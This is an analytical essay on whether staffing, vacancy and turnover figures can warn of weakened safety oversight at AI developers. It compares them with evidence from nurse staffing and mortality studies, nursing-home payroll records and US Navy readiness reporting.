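# Staffing and turnover as indicators of safety capacity at AI developers

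## What staffing figures measure and what they are taken to show

Staffing figures record how many people work in a team, how many of its posts are vacant and how quickly people leave. Hospitals, navies and research agencies routinely collect them. Outsiders have begun to use such figures to judge how well companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, can check their own models for danger. It is still unclear whether the figures can show this, and in particular whether they change before something goes wrong.

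Safety staff are the people whose main work is safety. They test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking into computer systems, and the testers often form a separate evaluation team. Safety staff also train models to behave as their developers intend, which is called alignment, and build safeguards such as filters and monitoring. Some decide whether a model meets the company's safety conditions for release. David Robinson, who left OpenAI in October 2026, wrote the safety reports published with each of its major models. Punto Informatico's *Ha scritto i report sulla sicurezza di OpenAI, poi se n'è andato* compared these reports to the leaflet in a box of medicine.

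Outsiders see very little of this work beyond what companies choose to publish, but they can see people leave. Safety researchers' departures from OpenAI in 2024 drew wide public comment. In February 2026, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had quit within a single week with warnings about risk. That September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the danger that AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention in the days after his announcement. By October, Punto Informatico had named six people who had left three companies and written that onlookers were starting to wonder what was going on inside.

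A list of announced departures leaves out people who left without an announcement, people who joined, and the size of the teams, so readers cannot calculate a turnover rate from it.

### The measures

Headcount is the number of people in a team on a given date. Full-time equivalent (FTE) counts them by working time. Statistics Finland's *Employees (FTE)* gives the example of two people who each work half-time for a year and together count as one. The OECD's *Frascati Manual* (2015), the international handbook on research statistics, defines both measures and separates an organisation's own employees from outside contributors. At an AI developer, the choice of measure and of whom to include can change the figure considerably. An engineer who splits the week evenly between safeguards and product work counts as one person in the safeguards headcount but half an FTE, and testers on contract may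 not be counted at all.

Three ratios build on these counts. Multiplied by 100, each gives a percentage.

- Vacancy rate = funded posts that are empty ÷ all funded posts
- Turnover rate = people who left the team in a period ÷ its average headcount in that period
- Safety share = safety headcount ÷ the developer's total headcount

Organisations calculate vacancy rates differently. NHS England's *Definition of Vacancies and Vacancy Rates* takes the funded workforce in full-time equivalents, subtracts the permanent and fixed-term staff in post, and divides the result by the funded workforce. A post that an agency worker covers still counts as vacant. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a job openings rate, which divides openings by employment plus openings. Its *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note* counts a job as open only if the employer is actively recruiting outsiders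 for it and the work could start within 30 days.

Suppose a safety team has 40 funded posts and 30 people, and the company is recruiting for four of the ten empty posts. The NHS method gives a vacancy rate of 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. The American method gives 4 ÷ 34, or about 12%. If the company freezes hiring, the American rate drops to zero and the NHS rate stays at 25%. If the company then cuts the ten empty posts from its budget, both rates are zero, though the team still has 30 people. A vacancy rate can also rise while staff numbers grow. Nursing in Practice reported a British health department statement that the NHS had record staff numbers despite record vacancy rates. The government said this was because the number of available posts was growing.

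Turnover figures can also mislead. The Bureau of Labor Statistics divides separations by employment and counts quits separately from layoffs and dismissals, which is useful because resignations and redundancies are evidence of different things about an employer. But it excludes transfers within the same location. If a safety researcher moves to a product team in the same building, the safety team loses a member but the move doesn't count as a separation. A team's turnover rate therefore has to count everyone who leaves the team, including those who stay at the company.

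A hypothetical case illustrates the measures. A developer employs 3,000 people, including 30 who work full-time on a safety team with 30 funded posts. Over a year, six of the 30 leave and the team replaces each one immediately, while the number of models it must test rises from five to ten.

| Measure | Start of year | End of year |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 30 | 30 |
| FTE | 30 | 30 |
| Vacancy rate | 0 ÷ 30 = 0% | 0 ÷ 30 = 0% |
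| Safety share | 30 ÷ 3,000 = 1% | 30 ÷ 3,000 = 1% |
| Turnover rate over the year | | 6 ÷ 30 = 20% |
| People per model | 30 ÷ 5 = 6 | 30 ÷ 10 = 3 |

Headcount, FTE, vacancy rate and safety share do not change. Turnover includes the six departures, but it would be 20% whether the team had five models to test or fifty. Only the last row shows that the work doubled, and calculating it requires a number that personnel records do not contain. No row measures the knowledge lost when the six people left.

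### From a departure to an incident

People who treat departures as a warning rely, usually without spelling it out, on a chain of four steps:

1. Safety staff leave.
2. Oversight capacity falls.
3. Oversight achieved falls.
4. Incidents become more likely.

The terms come from *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which proposes ways to track how far AI systems are taking over AI research. The paper defines oversight as the extent to which an organisation understands its development work and exercises informed control over it. Oversight capacity is the ability to do this, and consists of expertise, human labour and monitoring tools. Oversight achieved is the checking and control that people actually carry out. Oversight demand is how much oversight the work needs. The oversight gap is demand minus oversight achieved, and is the quantity that ultimately matters.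 The paper looks at changes in demand rather than its absolute level, because different actors would trade safety against cost and speed differently.

Suppose that in the invented case a proper test of one model takes roughly five person-years, so demand rises from 25 person-years to 50. If the six newcomers work at half speed in their first year, capacity is 27 person-years, which leaves a gap of 23 even if the team spends every hour on testing. Turnover accounts for three of those person-years and the growth in the work for the other 20. Person-years are a crude measure of expertise, and a different guess about the newcomers would change the split. But in a field where the number and difficulty of models grow quickly, rising demand could easily outweigh any change in staffing.

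Each step of this inference can fail, starting with the claim that the team has shrunk. News reports count the people who leave but seldom those who join. The labour market for AI researchers is unusually fluid. Fortune (2026) describes pay on the scale of professional sport and researchers moving rapidly between rival companies. An analysis that the data firm Zeki Data shared with the magazine found that OpenAI and Anthropic were gaining engineering talent overall, while Google DeepMind was losing it. The analysis covers engineers in general, so it does not show whether any safety team grew or shrank, but it does show that a company can be in the news for resignations while gaining staff overall.

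A real loss of staff need not reduce capacity in proportion. Better monitoring tools may replace some labour, and an experienced recruit may contribute more than the person who left. But if only one researcher understands how a safeguard works, that person's resignation may reduce capacity more than six others combined. Chan and colleagues include researcher headcount among their proposed metrics, but warn that it also changes with funding cycles, labour market conditions and shifts in strategy.

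The link between capacity and oversight achieved is weaker still, in my judgement the weakest in the chain.

 

Chan and colleagues point out that an organisation may have the means to oversee its work but not do so, because of cost or negligence. A fully staffed team cannot test a model properly if managers give it four days for work that needs four weeks. A team that has lost staff may still finish every required test by dropping its longer-term research, and the effects of that appear years later or never.

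Finally, less checking does not necessarily lead to more incidents. The need for checking may have fallen at the same time, or it may have risen with no change in staff. For example, Hiscott and Hendrycks report concern that GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026, is harder to monitor for misaligned behaviour. Whether a lapse does any damage also depends largely on luck, so a company can have weak oversight for a long time without an incident.

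A resignation can also be informative in a way that does not depend on the chain, because the person who leaves may have seen a problem. The departure is then testimony, and its value depends on what the person knew and why they left. In that case weak oversight would precede the resignation, but the resignation could still precede an incident and so serve as a warning. Robinson's stated reasons fit this pattern, and hiring a replacement would not address them. According to Business Today's *'Not nearly careful enough'*, he objected to a fast-moving development culture and wanted safeguards like those of nuclear power and aviation.

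Turnover can also differ from what staff say about risk. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that when Coxon resigned, important members of staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. A turnover rate counts Coxon but not those colleagues. It also gives the same weight to a researcher who resigns in protest and one who leaves for a better-paid job.

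### Leading and lagging indicators

Industries with rare but very large accidents faced the problem of early warning long before AI developers did. In 2006, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published a guide to it, *Developing process safety indicators*, written with the Chemical Industries Association. The guide says that too many organisations rely on failure data, and so discover a weakness only after something has gone wrong. Chance often determines whether a failure is minor or catastrophic, so a clean accident record is poor evidence that the controls work.

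The guide pairs two kinds of measure for each important safety control. A leading indicator is a routine check that people are carrying out key actions as intended, such as the percentage of safety-critical equipment inspected on schedule. A lagging indicator shows when a desired safety outcome has not been achieved. This can happen without anyone being injured, and a near miss counts if a significant control failed.

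The worked example in HSE's guide is a site that stores bulk chemicals and moves them between ships, tanks and lorries. The lagging indicator for staff competence is the number of transfers that go wrong because staff lacked the knowledge or experience to act correctly. The leading indicator is the percentage of staff involved in transfers who have the required competence. HSE does not use headcount or turnover to measure competence, but it lists a reduction of staff or a loss of competence as a reason to review the whole set of indicators.

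At an AI developer, a leading indicator in this sense might be the share of required danger tests that qualified staff finish before a release. The matching lagging indicator would be the number of times a released model does something the tests should have caught. Headcount and turnover are further removed from outcomes, because they are among the conditions that make such tests possible. According to the guide, if the leading indicators look poor while the lagging indicator stays satisfactory, managers are probably measuring something too far removed from the control. If the leading indicators are on target and closely tied to the control, yet outcomes are poor, the control itself probably does not work. This diagnosis requires both kinds of indicator, and outsiders generally have neither for AI safety teams.

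Each leading indicator also needs a tolerance, the point at which senior managers must hear about a deviation. HSE wants the management team, rather than the person responsible for the activity, to set it. It sees little point in collecting the data unless someone follows up.

IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, says that leading metrics give an opportunity to manage developments but do not predict the future. The word "leading" has two meanings. HSE uses it for measures of the inputs to safety. In a stricter sense, a leading measure changes before the harm it is meant to warn of. A staffing figure may meet HSE's definition by design, but only a record of cases can show that it changes before harm occurs.

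### Misses, false alarms and chance

An indicator gives useful warning if it has few misses (oversight weakens but the indicator stays within its tolerance), has few false alarms (the indicator crosses its tolerance but nothing has weakened), and leaves enough time to act. A company needs months to recruit and train a safety researcher, so a figure reported once a year may come too late to help.

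Small teams make all of this difficult. Take a team of 30 in which each person has a 15% chance of leaving in a given year, independently of the others. The number of departures then follows a binomial distribution:

P(exactly k people leave) = C(30, k) × 0.15^k × 0.85^(30 − k)

Here C(30, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of 30. The average is 4.5 departures a year. In 88% of years the number falls between two and seven, so the turnover rate can vary from 7% to 23% even if nothing at the company changes. Six or more people leave in 29% of years, so the six departures in the invented case are not unusual.

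The 15% is an assumption, but retention data give a rough check on it. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, found that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* says the Anthropic figure covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023, whereas Fortune (2025) described it as covering people hired over the last two years, which would be a different group. If employees left at an even rate over the two years, annual losses were about 11% at Anthropic, 12% at DeepMind, 18% at OpenAI and 20% at Meta. The assumed 15% is near the middle of that range, though these are an investor's estimates for whole companies, not for safety teams.

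Judging whether six departures in a year from a team of 30 are alarming requires knowing the team's normal turnover rate. Six or more departures happen by chance in roughly one year in ten if that rate is 11% a year, and in more than half of all years if it is 20%.

Suppose something has gone wrong and the chance of leaving has doubled, from 15% to 30%. An observer decides how many departures there must be before raising the alarm.

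| Alarm at | False alarms, if the rate is still 15% | Misses, if the rate has doubled to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or more departures | 29% | 8% |
| 8 or more departures | 7% | 28% |
| 10 or more departures | 1% | 59% |

No row in the table gives a reliable test, and even the middle row is less reliable than it looks because real trouble is rare. If the departure rate doubles in one year out of ten and stays at 15% in the rest, only about half of the years with eight or more departures are years in which the rate has doubled. An observer who watches five such teams, all with a stable 15% rate, has about a 30% chance of seeing at least one lose eight or more people in a year, and news coverage will focus on that team.

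Faster reporting reveals changes sooner but adds noise. In a stable team of 30 with 15% yearly turnover, three people leave in about 12% of quarters, and this happens at least once in nearly four years out of ten. If departures continued at that pace, they would amount to 40% a year, so one such quarter could be mistaken for a collapse. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) also cautioned that the small headcounts and brief records of Anthropic and OpenAI made their retention hard to assess, and a safety team is only a fraction of either company.

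The binomial calculation probably understates the random variation in departures, because people do not leave independently. A researcher who joins a rival may bring two colleagues, and a start-up may hire half a team in a month. Such clusters make large numbers of departures more likely than the table shows, for reasons unrelated to how the company treats safety.

The calculation tests whether the underlying rate of leaving has changed, which is a question about causes. Even if the eight departures were a coincidence, the team has less capacity than before until the company replaces those people and the newcomers learn the work.

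## Hospitals and nursing homes, where staffing has been tested against harm

Nursing offers a much larger record of cases than AI development does. The number of nurses on duty varies from shift to shift, and hospitals record every death. Researchers have used these records for decades to study whether patients are more likely to die when fewer nurses are at work. Most of the studies suggest that they are, although the effect is small and researchers needed very large samples to detect it. In US nursing homes, researchers could also compare self-reported staffing figures with payroll records after the federal government switched from one to the other.

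### Comparisons between hospitals

*Hospital Nurse Staffing and Patient Mortality, Nurse Burnout, and Job Dissatisfaction* (Aiken, Clarke and colleagues, 2002) compared 168 hospitals in Pennsylvania. The researchers asked 10,184 nurses how many patients each had cared for on their last shift, and used the average at each hospital as its staffing level. Of the 232,342 surgical patients they studied, about 2% died within 30 days of admission. Each extra patient per nurse was associated with 7% higher odds of death, after adjustment for how ill the patients were and for the hospital's size, teaching role and technology. Because deaths were rare, this is almost the same as a 7% higher probability of death. The researchers estimated that about five more patients in every 1,000 would die if every hospital moved from four patients per nurse to eight.

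Aiken and colleagues explain this by describing nurses as a round-the-clock surveillance system. Nurses notice when a patient gets worse and call for help, and a nurse with eight patients has less time to watch each one. The researchers found the same 7% among patients who had developed complications, for whom early detection matters most. Safety staff who monitor an AI model for signs of trouble do similar work.

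But a comparison between hospitals can't show that low staffing caused the deaths. Hospitals with few nurses may also have older equipment or less experienced surgeons. Before adjustment, the odds of death rose by 14% per extra patient, twice the adjusted figure. So differences the researchers could measure accounted for about half of that increase, and differences they couldn't measure may account for more of it.

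The direction of causation is also unclear, because a hospital where many patients die may struggle to keep its nurses. Aiken and colleagues repeated the analysis using only patients discharged after the survey and got similar results. This only partly addresses the problem, since a hospital that was short of nurses in 1999 had probably been short in 1998 too. The researchers wrote that ruling out that bad outcomes led to low staffing would require data following hospitals over time. Ranking AI developers by the size of their safety teams raises the same difficulties, with only a handful of companies to compare instead of 168 hospitals.

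Aiken and colleagues also found that each extra patient per nurse was associated with 23% higher odds of burnout and 15% higher odds of job dissatisfaction. Among nurses who were both burned out and dissatisfied, 43% intended to leave within a year, compared with 11% of nurses who were neither. The researchers did not know how many actually left. Still, the result suggests that turnover could also serve as a warning of overload. If departures are a symptom of overload, a wave of resignations could be informative even if the company replaced everyone the next day.

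### Comparisons within a hospital

Needleman, Buerhaus and colleagues (2011), in *Nurse Staffing and Inpatient Hospital Mortality*, avoided many of these problems by studying a single large academic hospital. They followed 197,961 admissions through 176,696 nursing shifts in 43 units between 2003 and 2006. The hospital had a system that assessed each patient's needs and set a target for nursing hours on every shift. Needleman and colleagues counted a shift as below target if it was at least eight hours short, the equivalent of one nurse missing for the whole shift. About 16% of shifts were that short.

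The researchers then counted how many of these shifts each patient had been through. Each one was associated with a 2% higher risk of death, so a patient who had been through five would have a risk about 10% higher than a similar patient who had been through none. When they counted only those in the previous six shifts, or two days, each was associated with a 5% higher risk.

This design supports a causal reading much better than a comparison between hospitals. A unit has largely the same surgeons, equipment and managers on well-staffed and short-staffed shifts, so these can't easily explain why more patients die after the short-staffed ones. The shortage also comes before the death. Other explanations would have to involve something that changes from one shift to the next and affects both nurses and patients. A flu outbreak, for instance, could keep nurses at home while it brings in sicker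 patients. Needleman and colleagues adjusted for patients' diagnoses and other illnesses, but their data did not include do-not-resuscitate orders.

They also found that each shift in which unusually many patients arrived, left or moved between units was associated with a 4% higher risk of death. Every admission and discharge takes up nurses' time, so a ward with its full number of nurses can still be overloaded. A safety team whose headcount stays at 30 while the number of models doubles could be overloaded in the same way. This finding is less robust than the one on staffing, because it disappeared when the researchers counted only the previous two days.

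The hospital's death rate was 61% of the rate expected for its mix of patients, and it usually met its staffing targets. Its short-staffed shifts were still more dangerous than the others, but an outsider who looked only at total deaths would have had no reason to worry.

Later studies used each ward's own normal staffing as the reference point. *Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality*, a study of 138,133 patients on general wards, found that the risk of death rose by 3% for every day on which a patient's ward had fewer registered nurses than its average. Zaranko, Sanford and colleagues (2022), in *Nurse staffing and inpatient mortality in the English National Health Service*, measured the share of each ward's target hours that nurses worked. Unlike a single ratio for all wards, these measures account for differences in need, such as an intensive care unit needing more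 nurses than a recovery ward.

Morioka, Moriwaki and colleagues (2026), in *Hospital Nurse Understaffing and Patient Mortality, Readmission, and Length of Stay*, applied the same idea to 82 wards in nine Japanese hospitals. They classed a patient as understaffed if nursing hours during the stay averaged less than the ward's median for the year. Of these patients, 3.3% died in hospital, compared with 2.5% of the others. But the understaffed patients were sicker on arrival, and more of them came by ambulance. When the researchers paired each one with a similar patient from the other group, the death rates were closer, at 3.1% and 2.8%.

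That remaining gap amounts to 98 more deaths among 28,846 patients than among the 28,846 they were paired with. Understaffing on evening and night shifts made no clear difference. The wards all met Japan's highest staffing standard for general wards, so the shortages were mild, and the researchers needed tens of thousands of patients to detect their effect.

### A change in the law

In 2016 the Australian state of Queensland set minimum nurse-to-patient ratios in selected hospitals. A summary by the Hartmann Science Center gives these as one nurse to four patients by day and one to seven at night. McHugh, Aiken and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality*, compared 27 hospitals that had to meet the ratios with 28 that did not. They took measurements before the rule and again two years later, covering more than 230,000 patients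 each time.

The odds of death within 30 days fell by 11% in the hospitals under the rule and rose by 7% in the others, though that rise could be due to chance. If the hospitals under the rule would otherwise have seen the same rise, the rule lowered the odds by about 17% (0.89 ÷ 1.07 = 0.83). The comparison is meant to account for anything that affected all of Queensland's hospitals between 2016 and 2018, such as better drugs or a mild winter.

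A policy change addresses reverse causation more directly than a comparison of shifts, because the extra nurses arrived when the government required them, not because of how a ward was doing. But the state did not pick the hospitals at random, and a hospital that has to meet a new rule may also improve in other ways. The researchers therefore also checked whether deaths fell more where staffing improved more. Each reduction of one patient per nurse was associated with 7% lower odds of death (95% confidence interval 1% to 14%).

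Aiken and colleagues found almost exactly the same thing in Pennsylvania with a weaker design. The agreement is encouraging, but the two studies are not fully independent, since Linda Aiken and Douglas Sloane worked on both and Queensland's health department helped to fund the later one.

*Nurse staffing levels and patient outcomes* (Dall'Ora, Saville and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 27 papers that measured staffing before outcomes. The reviewers judged only three to be at low risk of bias, twelve at serious risk and five at critical risk. The papers measured staffing too differently for the reviewers to combine their results into one estimate. Overall, the evidence pointed to fewer deaths where there were more registered nurses, but was less clear for other outcomes. The abstract calls a causal link "plausible", which fits the quality of the papers better than the phrase "little room for doubt"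 in a shorter version written for social media.

The reviewers thought the weakest papers probably understated the benefit of nurses. Managers send more nurses to the wards with the sickest patients, who are the most likely to die. Unless researchers adjust fully for illness, the extra nurses will look useless or even harmful. Similarly, an AI developer may enlarge its safety team because it expects its next model to be dangerous, and a simple comparison would then link large teams to dangerous models.

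Nearly all of this evidence concerns registered nurses, and studies of less qualified staff have had mixed results. In the study of 138,133 patients, mortality was higher on wards with either few or many nursing assistants. London South Bank University's *Fewer registered nurse hours available to patients linked to higher hospital death* describes a study of English hospitals. Alison Leary, a co-author of the study, said that adding support staff did not compensate for the loss of registered nurses. *Improving patient safety by optimizing the use of nursing human resources* notes that hospitals can maintain bedside staffing numbers with overtime and less qualified staff, but that earlier studies linked both to more harm. A headcount that combined all these staff would stay the same while care got worse.

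These studies measured how many nurses were at work, which reflects patients' care more directly than a turnover rate does. None tested whether resignations predict deaths. Their results therefore support using turnover figures only to the extent that departures leave shifts short-staffed or remove experienced people.

### Dividing the staff available by the staff required

Setting a target like the one in Needleman's hospital requires a method for working out how many people a job needs. The World Health Organization's *Workload Indicators of staffing need (WISN)* describes one for health workers, which starts from a worker's workload and applies a time standard to each part of it. Businesses had long used this principle when several countries began to try it in health care in the late 1990s.

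The calculation starts with the hours one person can work in a year. For example, nurses at a hypothetical clinic are due to work 260 days a year. After 25 days of holiday, 10 public holidays and 5 sick days, each nurse is available for 220 days, or 1,760 hours at eight hours a day.

The next step is to list the main activities and decide how long each takes when someone does it properly, which is called the activity standard. Dividing 1,760 hours by the standard gives the number of cases one nurse could handle in a year if they did nothing else. Dividing the clinic's actual cases by that number gives the number of nurses needed.

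| Activity | Time per case | Cases per nurse per year | Cases at the clinic | Nurses needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | 20 minutes | 5,280 | 15,840 | 3.0 |
| Delivery | 8 hours | 220 | 440 | 2.0 |

That comes to five nurses, but it leaves out work that is not for any one patient. If record-keeping and meetings take up 20% of every nurse's time, only 80% is left for patients, and the clinic needs 5 ÷ 0.8 = 6.25 nurses. Other duties fall only on certain nurses. If one nurse spends 440 hours a year supervising students, this adds 440 ÷ 1,760 = 0.25 nurses, for a total of 6.5.

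The final step compares this requirement with the staff the clinic has. If it employs five nurses, it is short by 1.5 and the ratio is 5 ÷ 6.5, or 0.77. A ratio below 1 means there are too few people for the work. If deliveries double, the requirement rises to 9 and the ratio falls to 0.56, even though no one has left.

For the invented AI developer described earlier, the same division gives 30 ÷ 25 = 1.2 at the start of the year and 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6 at the end. This ratio comes closer to the oversight gap than any of the usual staffing measures, but it assumes that a proper test of one model takes five person-years, and the method is only as accurate as its time standards. If the clinic's managers decide that a consultation takes ten minutes instead of twenty, the requirement drops from 6.5 nurses to about 4.6 and the ratio rises from 0.77 to 1.08, which turns the shortage into a surplus with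 the same nurses and patients.

*Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes* applied a ratio of this kind to 183,085 patients in eight public hospitals in Catalonia. On average, patients needed 4.5 hours of nursing a day and the wards had 2.6 available. Coverage, defined as available hours divided by required hours, averaged 65.5%. Patients with coverage above 90% had a 59% lower risk of death than the rest.

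That effect is far larger than in the other studies, and probably too large to come from nursing alone. Sicker patients require more hours of nursing, which lowers their coverage even if the number of nurses stays the same, and they are also more likely to die. Part of the result may therefore reflect illness that the researchers did not fully adjust for. A ratio of available to required safety staff would have the same flaw if it were used to predict incidents. A more dangerous model would require more safety staff and so lower the ratio, but the ratio alone would not show whether a later incident came from the staff shortage or from the model.

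### Nursing homes and the payroll record

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the US federal agency that runs the main public health insurance programmes, rates nursing homes from one to five stars, based partly on staffing. For years it relied on staffing figures that homes reported themselves, covering a short period around their annual inspection. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019) quotes researchers who described these figures as open to reporting bias and "rarely audited to ensure accuracy".

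The Affordable Care Act, the US health reform law, required better staffing data. Since 2016, nursing homes have had to submit payroll-linked records of the hours each category of staff worked each day. CMS has used this system, the Payroll-Based Journal, for its star ratings since April 2018.

*Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations* (Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski, 2019) used a year of these records from more than 15,000 homes. *Nursing Home Staffing Levels Often Fall Below CMS Expectations* (Kacik, 2019) reported that homes' self-reported staffing figures were higher than the payroll figures 70% of the time.

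Grabowski gave two likely reasons for the gap. The older figures did not come from payroll, so homes had more room to overstate them. They also covered the days around an inspection, and the payroll data show that staffing rises then and returns to normal after the inspectors leave. A home could therefore have reported accurate figures for those days, which would have passed an audit, and still given a false picture of the rest of the year.

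Daily records also show variation that an average hides. CMS calculates an expected staffing level for each home based on how much care its residents need. According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center, 54% of homes met their expected total on fewer than one day in five. Staffing in every category fell sharply at weekends, so a home with an adequate yearly average could still be badly short of staff every Sunday.

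The US health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG) found signs that homes respond to how CMS uses the figures. In 2018 CMS announced that a home would drop to one star for staffing if it had seven or more days in a quarter with no registered nurse. Afterwards, 27% fewer homes reported any such days, but 7% more reported days with a registered nurse present for less than the required eight hours. The inspector general considered this an overall improvement, and it probably was, since having a nurse for four hours is better than having none. But some homes seem to have done only enough to avoid the penalty, by going from zero nurse hours a day to a few.

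In 2019 Medicare required nursing homes to have a registered nurse present for eight hours a day and a registered or licensed practical nurse at all times, but it set no minimum ratio of staff to residents. HHS OIG found that CMS used the payroll data to calculate and publish star ratings but not to enforce these daily requirements. Weekends accounted for 65% of the days on which homes reported less staffing than the rules required.

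Payroll records also made it possible to measure turnover, which CMS has published for individual homes since 2022. CMS can follow each worker's hours through an anonymous identifier. If a regular member of the nursing staff works no hours for 60 consecutive days, CMS counts that person as having left. It then divides the year's departures by the number of regular nursing staff. CMS publishes the number of administrators who left over the year instead of a percentage, which would mean little because a home usually has only one administrator at a time.

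This method covers people who leave without an announcement, but nobody can identify a departure until two months after it happens, and a nurse who takes three months of leave counts as having left.

Nursing homes' outcome data are harder to trust than their staffing data. In *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels*, Grabowski told McKnight's that most of the quality measures on the government's comparison website still came from the homes themselves. CMS rarely audited figures such as the number of residents with pressure ulcers, so he expected them to be biased in the same way as the old staffing reports. A study that compared accurate staffing data with these figures could be misleading, because a home with more nurses may examine its residents more carefully, record more ulcers, and so look worse than a home that missed them. Studies of hospital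 deaths largely avoid this problem because hospitals record deaths regardless of how many nurses are on duty.

### What carries over to AI safety teams

Incidents at AI developers are more like pressure ulcers than deaths, because someone has to notice that a model has behaved dangerously. The public often learns of an incident only because the company discloses it. A well-staffed safety team will probably find more incidents than a depleted one, so observers who counted published incidents could conclude that safety staff make things worse. To test staffing against harm, they would need incidents that come to light whether or not the developer is looking for them, such as an attack that the victim discovers.

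There are also far too few cases. Suppose a developer has a serious incident in 20% of years with a full safety team and 40% of years with a depleted one. That effect would be much larger than any the hospital studies found, except the doubtful Catalan one. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 80 developer-years of data with full teams and another 80 with depleted ones. Five developers would take more than 30 years to produce that much data, and the work would change radically in that time.

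Studying smaller, more frequent events could help. A developer might record how often a required test finishes late or a safeguard fails in an internal exercise, and compare months when the safety team was short-staffed with months when it was not. This would copy the within-hospital design, and the company's culture, management and technology would stay roughly constant from month to month. Only the company could make the comparison unless it shared its records. The comparison would also cover only minor failures, and it is uncertain whether these have the same causes as a catastrophe.

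Understaffing may also take longer to cause harm at an AI developer than in a hospital. Needleman and colleagues found that understaffed shifts had their strongest effect within two days. At an AI developer, a researcher who leaves in March might have found a flaw in a model that the company releases in October, when the team may be fully staffed again. Comparing staffing and incidents in the same month would miss the connection. If researchers instead tried many different delays, they would probably find one that fits by chance, because there are so few incidents.

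The methods of collecting staffing data apply to AI developers better than the effect sizes do. Daily payroll records would show outsiders who joins a company as well as who leaves, and would prevent the company from reporting its staffing only for a date when it looked good. Surveys of AI developers still depend on what the companies are willing to report, as the nursing home figures did before 2016. The law now requires nursing homes to submit payroll data.

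Even with payroll data, someone would have to decide which employees count as safety staff. Inspectors can look up a registered nurse's licence, which makes it hard for a nursing home to pass off an assistant as a nurse. AI safety researchers have no licence. If regulators or investors rewarded a high share of safety staff, a developer could move product engineers into the safety department without changing their work, and payroll data would not reveal this.

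## US Navy readiness reports before the 2017 collisions

The US armed forces track staffing in more detail than nursing homes do. Units report how many of the people they need are available, how many are trained for their posts, and whether enough are senior. The Navy had such figures in 2017, when two of its destroyers collided with merchant ships about two months apart, killing 17 sailors. Auditors had warned for years that crews were overworked and undertrained.

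### How a unit gets its rating

Department of Defense policy requires military units to report their readiness. The U.S. Army's *Army Unit Status Reporting and Force Registration* (2010) requires each Army unit to rate its people, the equipment it has, the condition of that equipment, and its training every month against what it needs to do the job it was designed for. The ordinary ratings run from level 1, which means the unit can do its whole job, to level 4, which means it needs more resources or training first. Superiors may still send a level 4 unit to do part of the job with what it has.

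The personnel level depends on three measures.

| Level | Available people ÷ required people | Available people qualified for their post ÷ required people | Average level for senior ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90–100% | 85–100% | 1.54 or less |
| 2 | 80–89% | 75–84% | 1.55–2.44 |
| 3 | 70–79% | 65–74% | 2.45–3.34 |
| 4 | 69% or less | 64% or less | 3.35 or more |

For the last column, the unit gives each of up to five groups of senior ranks a rating from 1 to 4, using the same percentages as for qualified people, and averages the ratings. The Army reissued the regulation in August 2022, according to GlobalSpec's *Army Unit Status Reporting and Force Registration* (2022), so the current bands may differ.

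The lowest of the three measures sets the personnel level, and the lowest of the four areas sets the overall rating. Suppose a unit requires 200 soldiers and has 184 available, or 92%, which is level 1. Only 144 of them are qualified for their posts, or 72% of the requirement, which is level 3. The senior ranks average 2.0, which is level 2. The personnel level is therefore 3. If the unit's equipment is at level 1 and its maintenance and training are at level 2, the overall rating is also 3. Averaging the four areas would give 2 and hide the shortage of qualified soldiers.

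The rating does not include turnover. Units calculate turnover separately by dividing departures over the past three months by the number of soldiers now assigned, and the Army treats the result as a sign of turmoil that could reduce readiness. But the hypothetical AI safety team that replaced six of its 30 people would still drop to level 2 if the six newcomers were not yet qualified, because it would have 100% of the people it requires but only 80% of the qualified people.

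A commander who thinks the overall rating is misleading may change it but must explain the change in the report. Most commanders can move the rating by one level on their own. A two-level change requires approval from a more senior officer or official unless the commander is a general, and only Army headquarters can approve a three-level change. In the example, the commander might raise the overall rating to 2 because 20 soldiers are about to finish a course.

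The commander can't change the personnel level, which stays at 3, or count soldiers as qualified because they seem competent, though their apparent competence can be a reason to adjust the overall rating. Readers can therefore see both the calculation and the commander's judgement. Seeing both is useful because commanders know things that the percentages don't measure, but may also want their unit to look ready.

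### Fill and fit

The Navy tracks its crews with two measures, fill and fit. Fill compares the number of people aboard a ship with the number of posts, and fit measures whether those people have the skill and experience the posts need. Since 2020, the law has required the Navy to notify Congress when a ship's enlisted fill is below 90%, or its fit below 87%, for more than 14 days in a quarter.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the fit figures were unreliable. *Navy Readiness*, published in April 2024, describes two calculation rules that let junior sailors count as filling more senior posts. When GAO recalculated fit for 177 ships without the broader rule, it fell by almost 6%. On Virginia-class attack submarines, it fell from about 90%, which is above the threshold below which the Navy must notify Congress, to about 67%.

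The other rule applies only to nuclear specialists. The aircraft carrier USS George Washington had 67 qualified mid-level electrical operators for its reactors with the rule and 35 without it. The submarine USS Montpelier had one supervisor in a laboratory specialty with the rule and none without it. These ships could have someone in every post and still lack the experienced people who train and check the others. Sailors in all 14 of GAO's discussion groups said their ships did not have enough supervisors.

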